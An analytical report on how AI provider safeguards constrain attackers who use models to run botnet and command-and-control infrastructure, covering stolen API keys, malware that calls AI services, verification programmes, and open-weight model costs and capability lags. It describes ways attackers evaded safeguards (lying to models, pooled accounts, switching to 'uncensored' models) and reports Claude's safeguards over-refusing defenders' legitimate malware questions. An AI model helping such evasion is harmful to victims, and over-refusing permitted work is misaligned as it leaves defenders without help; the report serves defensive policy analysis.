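Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing ways to detect multi-step misuse, such as long runs in which an agent chooses its own next move and uses hacking tools connected to it. The highest-risk accounts often use ordinary techniques, so monitoring how people use an agent should catch some attackers who would get past a list of forbidden techniques. But many honest programmers also leave agents running for hours, so this approach will produce false alarms.

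### How long operations lasted

Providers rarely report both when an attacker started using a model and when they banned the account. The available figures measure different things, and only three of the five below come from an AI company. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) describes Bissa scanner, an operation that broke into websites more than 900 times and collected passwords and keys. The operator used Claude Code to understand and fix its software.

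| Operation | Known duration | What the duration covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bandcampro | 34 days | His logged sessions with Gemini |
| A French-speaking political hacker | About a month | A campaign that used Claude |
| An affiliate of ShinyHunters | About three weeks | Use of one stolen key to an AI service |
| GTG-10007 | At least a month | One workflow that searched for software flaws |
| Bissa scanner | More than six months | Activity on the operator's server, with or without AI |

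The middle three rows come from Anthropic, which says it disrupted all the operations in its September 2026 report. They suggest that attackers can keep going for weeks before a provider stops them. But none of these figures measures the time from the first misuse to the ban, and the accounts aren't typical. Anthropic couldn't report on attackers it never noticed, and it had little reason to write a case study about any it banned within an hour.

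Some attackers need much less time. According to Anthropic, one ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban after three weeks would come too late to prevent a break-in like that.

Someone who runs infrastructure needs help for as long as it lasts, so a ban after three weeks may well come in the middle of the job. The immediate effect could still be small, because the C2 server doesn't need the model to work, and the bots will keep contacting the server after the operator loses the account. The ban disrupts the operation only if something breaks before the operator finds a replacement. If faults occur at random about once a week and it takes a day to get a new account, the chance of a fault during that day is about 13%.

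An operator's notes also make it easier to recover from a ban. Bandcampro's agent needed only three short text files to rebuild his C2 server, and he could have given those files to another company's model. If he had been banned, he would have lost the unfinished session and whatever the agent had not written down. Someone like the bulk-mail operator would lose more, because that platform was so tangled that its operator had to ask the AI who had changed what.

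### What the provider's records give away

To have an agent repair something, an operator has to show it the broken part. TEMP.Zagros, a hacking group that works for the Iranian state, asked Gemini for help with a script that received and ran commands. The script contained an encryption key and the domain of the group's C2 server. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this information helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign, not only its use of Gemini. Google doesn't report what happened to the server.

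This constraint should limit infrastructure work more than malware writing. An attacker can have a model write a password stealer without revealing where it will be used. But to repair a C2 server, the model needs the server's address and usually a login, both of which the Turkish-speaking miner supplied.

Records can also link servers and domains that look unrelated from outside. Anthropic describes about 70 fake news websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The sites shared hosting, and Anthropic connected them to a single Claude account and traced them to an advertising agency in France. This was an influence campaign, but a botnet operator who manages many domains through one account takes the same risk.

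People also tend to mention things about themselves. Anthropic knew what the two students in GTG-10007 were studying and which security company one of them had interned at. How much being identified hurts an attacker depends on where they live. Criminals may stop work when somebody publishes their names, as Lumma's troubles suggest, but a state's own hackers have little reason to fear the police at home.

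Attackers can use somebody else's account, so that the provider's records lead first to the victim. The contents of the sessions may still identify the attacker, because an agent needs a server's real address to fix it.

### The cost of access

A few hundred dollars a month is little compared with a Conti employee's pay, so price alone is unlikely to stop an established group. Price seems to matter more to beginners. Providers measure and bill use in tokens, which are pieces of text, and one novice in the Talos study kept telling the model to use as few as possible.

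Continuous monitoring is one of the more expensive ways to use a model. An agent that checks a botnet every five minutes makes 8,640 checks in a 30-day month. That would cost $86 at an assumed one cent per check, or $864 at ten cents, which is about half of what Conti paid an average employee monthly. An operator could save most of that by leaving the routine checks to an ordinary script.

Usage limits and bans seem to hinder attackers, judging by the effort some put into avoiding them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described China-linked groups using tools to register accounts automatically or to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some attackers also used free trials to cut costs. Google thinks attackers now access AI models on an industrial scale.

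An attacker who pools accounts has a second set of infrastructure to maintain. Accounts close, payment methods fail, and the relay that distributes requests among the accounts can break. A member of the team that investigated the Bissa scanner operation told iTnews that its operator had trouble keeping such a relay reliable. Pooling also leaves traces. Google suggests that providers look for the network addresses of services that combine many accounts, which could expose a whole pool at once.

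### Malware that depends on an AI service

In most of the cases so far, the attacker used AI to build or repair something that then ran without AI. Some malware contacts an AI company's service while running, which lets the company interfere with the malware directly.

SesameOp is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a computer. Microsoft (2025) found it in July 2025 while investigating attackers who had been inside an organisation's network for several months. SesameOp received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants that can also store messages. The operator left an encrypted command there, and SesameOp collected it, ran it on the infected computer and posted the encrypted result for the operator to pick up.

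The attackers behind SesameOp used OpenAI roughly as they might have used a file-sharing website, because a company's security staff would see only a connection to a well-known service. No AI model read the messages or chose the commands, so SesameOp is an example of malicious infrastructure on an AI company's servers, but not of uplift from AI. Safeguards that look for harmful requests to a model would have had nothing to examine.

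OpenAI nevertheless controlled the channel. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the key and the account that the attackers appeared to have used. It also planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, which would have broken SesameOp anyway. Microsoft doesn't report whether the attackers had another way in. They had a complex arrangement of other malicious programs inside the network, so losing this channel would not necessarily have removed the attackers.

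In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware whose author intended it to ask the Gemini model for new versions of its own code that antivirus software wouldn't recognise. One variant was supposed to rewrite itself completely every hour. The samples were unfinished. Some had the function for installing the new code switched off, and Google saw no evidence that the malware could break into a device or network.

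Each copy of PROMPTFLUX contained a key to Gemini. If Google disables a key, every copy that relies on it loses access at the same time. Google disabled the account and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, and used what it learned to improve Gemini's refusals and its classifiers.

The design would also have been hard to hide on a large botnet. If 100,000 machines each sent a rewrite request every hour, Google would receive 2.4 million requests a day for help avoiding antivirus software. PROMPTFLUX's author may have foreseen this kind of problem, because the malware included a way to limit its requests.

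PROMPTSPY, a later backdoor for Android phones, uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the screen. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that its operators can send it a new Gemini key through its C2 server without reinstalling anything. Google disabled PROMPTSPY's assets too, but an operator with another key and a working C2 server could restore the AI features. Defenders would then also have to find the new key or cut off the server.

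Malware that relies on a monitored AI service is unusually exposed to the provider, and it can do little that a conventional program couldn't. A bot that follows fixed instructions keeps working even if an AI company cuts off the attacker's access.

### Filters, verification and a pause

Providers have several layers of safeguards. Anthropic lists usage policies, model training, tests for harmful output and enforcement during use. Investigators then look into suspicious accounts and ban them, and Anthropic shares technical details of what they find with governments and other companies. Such sharing helped in the SesameOp case, where OpenAI acted on evidence from Microsoft.

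Anthropic blocks two kinds of request, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. The first kind is for things that almost nobody needs for defence, such as ransomware or bulk data theft. Customers can't get this block lifted through the ordinary application process. The second kind is for high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for permission to do more of it.

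Since 6 October 2026, the programme has had three levels of access for Anthropic's newer models: Defense, Red Team (for people who test security by attacking it) and Specialized Access. Anthropic restricts the programme to paying customers. Specialized Access is not available through other companies' products, according to Anthropic's instructions for applicants.

It is easier to verify who somebody is than what they intend to do. The GTG-10007 student with the internship might have seemed a plausible applicant. But a verified attacker has given the provider a name, which makes the provider's records more dangerous to them. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the programme's application form, says that organisations with a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data, are not currently eligible.

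These safeguards are poorly suited to infrastructure work. Restarting a server, renewing a login or diagnosing a failed connection is neither obviously prohibited nor obviously high-risk. A filter that examines one request at a time will let most of these requests through, and should, because nearly everyone who makes them is honest. The provider has to rely on patterns across the account, and it has published much less about how well its methods for detecting those work.

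In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks depends on what safeguards its developer builds and how well the developer tests them. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei acknowledged such delays are costly.

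The pause keeps attackers from using Anthropic's unreleased models, but they can still use the models they already have. Bandcampro's server move required no model better than the Gemini available in March 2026. The pause could matter more to attackers who want an agent to manage a complicated network alone, since today's public models may not be reliable enough. By pausing, Anthropic also admits that it doesn't consider its present filters good enough for its next models. Anthropic has good reason to defend its safeguards, so this admission gives Talos's criticism some support.

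### The cost to defenders

Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. To stop a piece of malware, they need to know which files it takes and which C2 server it contacts. AppSec Santa describes asking Claude Code these questions about a worm (a self-spreading program) that stole login tokens from people who used AI coding agents. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request and referred the user to the verification programme.

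Some blocked requests seem to have had even less to do with attacking anyone. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) recounts triggering the safeguards by asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

Long sessions make the problem worse. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that when earlier parts of a conversation had set off the safeguards, Claude could reject even a simple follow-up message, so researchers had to start again. One called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". A provider needs to take the whole conversation into account to notice a botnet's operator, but this also means that a defender who has spent an afternoon explaining a piece of malware to the model may lose that work.

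These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the safeguards block honest work. They all date from the spring of 2026, before Anthropic reorganised its verification programme. Still, the safeguards burden some defenders more than others. A large security company can get its staff verified, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have to pay for a subscription before applying. A blocked attacker can lie, move to another service or do without. A defender may have no time for any of these during an incident, and most wouldn't want to lie.

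Safeguards that slow defenders down help attackers, so any estimate of what safeguards achieve should include that effect. Blocking a request for mass data theft hardly affects honest users, but blocking questions about C2 servers could easily do more harm than good, because the people who most need to understand a C2 server quickly include those trying to shut it down.

### The other companies that are watching

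Attackers who use AI still depend on hosting companies, domain sellers and tunnelling services, which can also notice them and cut them off. On 23 March, bandcampro relied on a company that rented him a server and on Cloudflare, whose tunnels connected the server to the clinic. Either company could have stopped the botnet at once by closing his account, whereas the eight computers would have kept contacting the server every five seconds if Google had closed his Gemini account.

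In that respect, hosts and tunnelling companies have more power over a botnet than an AI provider does, but they usually know less about it. A host may see only encrypted traffic from a rented machine, while the AI provider may have a written description of what the machine is for. They could therefore do more together than separately, if the provider gives the host the address of a C2 server and the host acts on it.

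AI does help operators with some obstacles in this layer. Bandcampro's agent got past Cloudflare's filter by itself, but that filter was only an automatic check on web traffic. If a company has decided to close an account, an agent can't solve that by debugging.

The operator can open another account, and software can speed that up too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used bots and commercial services to pass sign-up and identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, then stored the accounts for later. Hosts that rely on similar checks could face the same problem. An agent may then have the next server running within six minutes, but the new host can close that account too once it receives a complaint it takes seriously.

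## Do stolen access and open-weight models remove those limits?

An attacker who wants to avoid an AI provider's monitoring can use a stolen key or login, or run an open-weight model. Stolen access mainly changes whose account the work appears under, and the work still goes through the provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's oversight, so an attacker may not need a provider at all. But these models are usually somewhat weaker, and someone has to supply a computer powerful enough to run them.

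### A month on other people's keys

A key is a long password that lets software use an AI service at the key owner's expense. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political hacker spent a month attacking European parties, media and think tanks, using AI only through stolen keys. Anthropic, which calls the campaign GTG-50029, reports that the hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker's software switched between keys, so its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

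Some of the work was infrastructure. The hacker used Claude to build a search engine for tens of millions of leaked and stolen personal records, then ran it as a set of anonymous websites. A month of stolen access was long enough to build it, and because the sites don't need an AI model to keep running, they could stay online after that access ended.

ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic groups as GTG-50014, stole AI keys from companies they had already broken into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One affiliate also kept building a website that sold stolen payment card details.

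Anthropic says a stolen key gives the thief something to sell, free computing, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The free computing is worth little to someone who mainly runs servers. AISI's test runs with two of Anthropic's Opus models cost about $85 per 100 million tokens. At that rate, one repair a day would cost about $26 a month if each repair session used a million tokens (an assumed figure).

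Stolen access is more useful as cover, because an investigation that starts from the account leads first to the wrong company. But the cover is weak, since the sessions can still reveal who the attacker is. Anthropic worked out which activity belonged to the attackers and published one affiliate's aliases. That affiliate had also left the address of one of his own servers exposed.

### What the provider can still do

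Requests made with a stolen key still go through the provider, which can apply the same refusals and classifiers. The provider may also notice something is wrong, because it knows how the owner normally uses the key. If a shop has used its key to answer questions about deliveries for a year, and the key is then used to repair servers in three countries, the change should stand out. The political hacker's blending made such a change harder to spot, but the odd requests were still there.

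The owner of a stolen key can also cut the attacker off by cancelling it after noticing a strange bill. If each key lasted three weeks, an operator would need about 17 a year. A pool of keys makes each loss less disruptive, but someone has to keep refilling the pool and maintain the relay that distributes requests among the keys. The operator of Bissa scanner found this difficult.

Anthropic says it disrupted all these operations, but a campaign that lasted three or four weeks was not caught quickly. A provider may also hesitate to disable a key that a paying customer's product depends on.

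Attackers didn't get the most closely guarded models through theft, at least in the cases Anthropic describes. The Russian-speaking criminal behind GTG-50020 stole keys from one AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

### Buying from a thief

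Attackers can buy access that others have stolen. Brokers sell stolen keys and logins, often to resellers who offer cheap access to well-known models and replace each key when it runs out.

One such reseller, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021, sold customers what they thought was discounted access to Claude, but passed their requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

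A botnet operator who buys access through a reseller, to avoid dealing with a company that might close the account, has more to lose than most customers. The reseller can read the address and login that the operator gives an agent to repair a C2 server. Booter operators already attack each other's systems, so a dishonest reseller might well take over the botnet.

### Where an open-weight model runs

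An attacker can use an open-weight model without running it, because the developer or any hosting company with suitable computers may sell access. The ToxNetV2 botnet's controller, for example, reaches the open-weight model GLM-5.2 through an Nvidia service, and Nvidia could cut off that access. Only an attacker who runs a private copy does not depend on an AI service.

| Constraint | Stolen key to a monitored service | Open-weight model through a hosting service | Private copy of an open-weight model |
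|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Unchanged | Often weak | Removable |
| Detection of patterns | Still possible, but mixed with the owner's use | Depends on the service | No AI company can see the requests |
| Loss of access | The provider or the owner can cancel the key | The service can close the account, but others offer the same model | A host can shut down a rented server |
| Records | With the provider, under the owner's name | May be with the service | With the attacker |
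| Cost | Paid by the victim | Low | High for a large model |

According to AISI, most safeguards don't work on a private copy of a model, because monitoring, classifiers and bans require somebody to control access to it. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

Recent open-weight models seldom refuse, even when unmodified. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, refused none of the offensive tasks that the testing company Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's.

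Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their perfect result for Claude is hard to reconcile with Cisco Talos's logs, in which attackers got past every company's models with simple lies. The two sources may cover different requests, or safeguards from different months. These doubts matter little for an attacker with a private copy of a model.

In one case, the attacker who wanted to find flaws in Telegram apps got past the main obstacle, a model's refusal, by changing models. After making no progress with the first model, the attacker moved to an "uncensored" one, a term that usually means an open-weight model with its refusals removed. According to Cisco Talos, the new model did the work quickly. The agent copied one app's database, which held records on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

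A private copy of a model also suits long-running infrastructure better because nobody else can change or retire it. The operator can write instructions for it once and reuse them for years. SesameOp, by contrast, relied on a service that OpenAI planned to retire.

Defenders also lose a source of information when attackers run a model on their own machines. Google learned the domain of TEMP.Zagros's C2 server because the group pasted it into Gemini. If the group had used a private copy of a model, investigators would have found that record only if they seized the group's machine or the group left it exposed.

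### Seven hundred gigabytes

GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. They take up 700 gigabytes at one byte each, or 350 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so it needs 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes at the same half a byte to one byte each.

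Typical malware takes up a few megabytes, while a 700-gigabyte model would take about 16 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. A hacked television couldn't store or run a model that large. Splitting the model among thousands of televisions would make it too slow to be useful, because they would have to exchange data over the internet for every word the model produced.

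The model would therefore usually run on a server that the operator controls, while the bots keep running small conventional programs. That server needs specialised chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. This is enough for GLM-5.3 at one byte per parameter, but not for Kimi K3 even at half a byte per parameter.

The table compares the monthly cost of one repair a day, again assuming a million tokens per repair. The first three rows use AISI's figures from mid-2026. The last two are based on an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip.

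| How the operator gets the model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic | $26 |
| GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices | $14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices | $0.36 |
| An eight-chip server rented for one hour a day | $720 |
| An eight-chip server rented all month | $17,280 |

The low prices are for shared services, which keep their chips busy with many customers' requests. An operator who wants to run the same model privately has to pay for chips that mostly sit idle. Renting the server all month would cost as much as paying nine or ten people on Mango's payroll at Conti. A large criminal group or a state could easily afford this, but a lone operator would probably use a shared service and accept whatever monitoring it does.

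Prices for shared services have been falling fast. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to run as American models of similar ability at agent work. AISI's figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may be lower than the cost of the computing. V4-Pro is also worse value for long jobs than its price suggests, because it performed much worse than Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated company network.

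A smaller model would avoid most of the hardware problem. One with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The Incalmo experiments suggest that a small model can do a lot if other software handles the details, and a botnet's control panel already handles some of them.

An operator who uses a private model also has to keep its server running, hide it and pay for it, and a hosting provider or the police can take it away. If the server fails, the agent can't repair it, because the agent's model was running on it.

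### Four months behind, or ten

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the leading models from February, but only about as well on simulated networks as those from the previous November.

Estimates for GLM-5.3 are similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. On general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

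These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. Public tests don't include the particular broken server an attacker needs to fix, so the longer lag may be a better guide to how far behind open models are at this work.

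A few months can also make a big difference when the best models are improving quickly. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, while the leading models completed 28.5. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

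GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap a month later. In Anthropic's own run of ExploitBench, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. But Mythos Preview dates from April, and its 14% success rate is far below the 49% that the government testers measured for the leading models in July. Unless the two set-ups differed a lot, GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model that was no longer among the leaders. GLM-5.3 also completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical test.

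Weaker models may fall short mainly in staying coherent and recovering from setbacks during long operations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that these problems explain more of the gap with stronger models than differences in basic security knowledge do.

### Does a server need the best model?

Routine server administration probably does not need a frontier model. It is mostly short, separate tasks, so a model that becomes unreliable on tasks lasting many hours can still do most of it.

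The nearest published measure is Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on version 2.1 and 28.3 on the harder version 3.0, according to eWeek. Ordinary upkeep is probably closer to version 2.1, though neither version was designed to measure it. The lower score suggests that the model may struggle with unusual faults, which are the ones an operator most wants help with.

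Bandcampro's server move, made in March 2026 with the Gemini model available at the time, offers another way to check. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, one of similar ability should have appeared between July and October 2026, and even with a ten-month lag it should appear by January 2027. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, rates that model's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 could complete half of software tasks that take an expert six and a half hours. Bandcampro's whole move took less than three hours, including his break.

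This comparison holds only if open-weight models lag on server work as they do on benchmarks, and nobody has tested that by repeating the move with one. Gemini also made mistakes that bandcampro was slow to notice. A less reliable model would make more mistakes, and unskilled operators are the least able to catch them. Experienced administrators could manage best with a weaker model, but although they would get more done with it, they could have done the work anyway.

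Attackers' own choices seem to point the other way. If free models were good enough, it is odd that criminals steal Claude keys, pay resellers for Claude, and attack thirty companies in the hope of getting a newer version. But they wanted these models largely for break-ins, where the strongest model makes more difference. Anthropic also sees only the attackers who choose Claude. And GTG-50021's customers paid for Claude and got something else, which suggests that at least some of them couldn't immediately tell. (Many may have been ordinary bargain hunters with undemanding questions.)

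An operator also doesn't have to use one model for everything. They could use an open-weight model for daily upkeep and ask Claude or Gemini only about the occasional fault they can't explain, with the incriminating details removed. The provider would see a few questions that any honest administrator might ask. It wouldn't see the pattern across 200 sessions that might have exposed the botnet, because those sessions would run on a computer it can't monitor.

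Monitoring therefore does less to limit help with routine infrastructure than help with advanced exploitation. When a provider refuses a request, the attacker can switch to the best model available without monitoring, and loses only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference was large for building attacks on Chrome in July 2026, but it may already be close to zero for restarting a command-and-control (C2) server.

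Restricting the best models also helps defenders less against malicious infrastructure than against software flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once a company has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers who later get an equally good model can't use that flaw against it. No equivalent fix would stop an operator from using an open-weight model to set up a server.

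Hosts, domain sellers and payment companies can still cut the operator off, whichever model the operator uses.

So far there is little sign that open-weight models have transformed cybercrime. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights that not much had visibly changed, and that even an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine. In late October, after a rush of serious software flaws, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous about it. He was testing predictions of disaster, and help with upkeep would be much harder to see, because a botnet that is back online in an hour instead of a day doesn't make the news.
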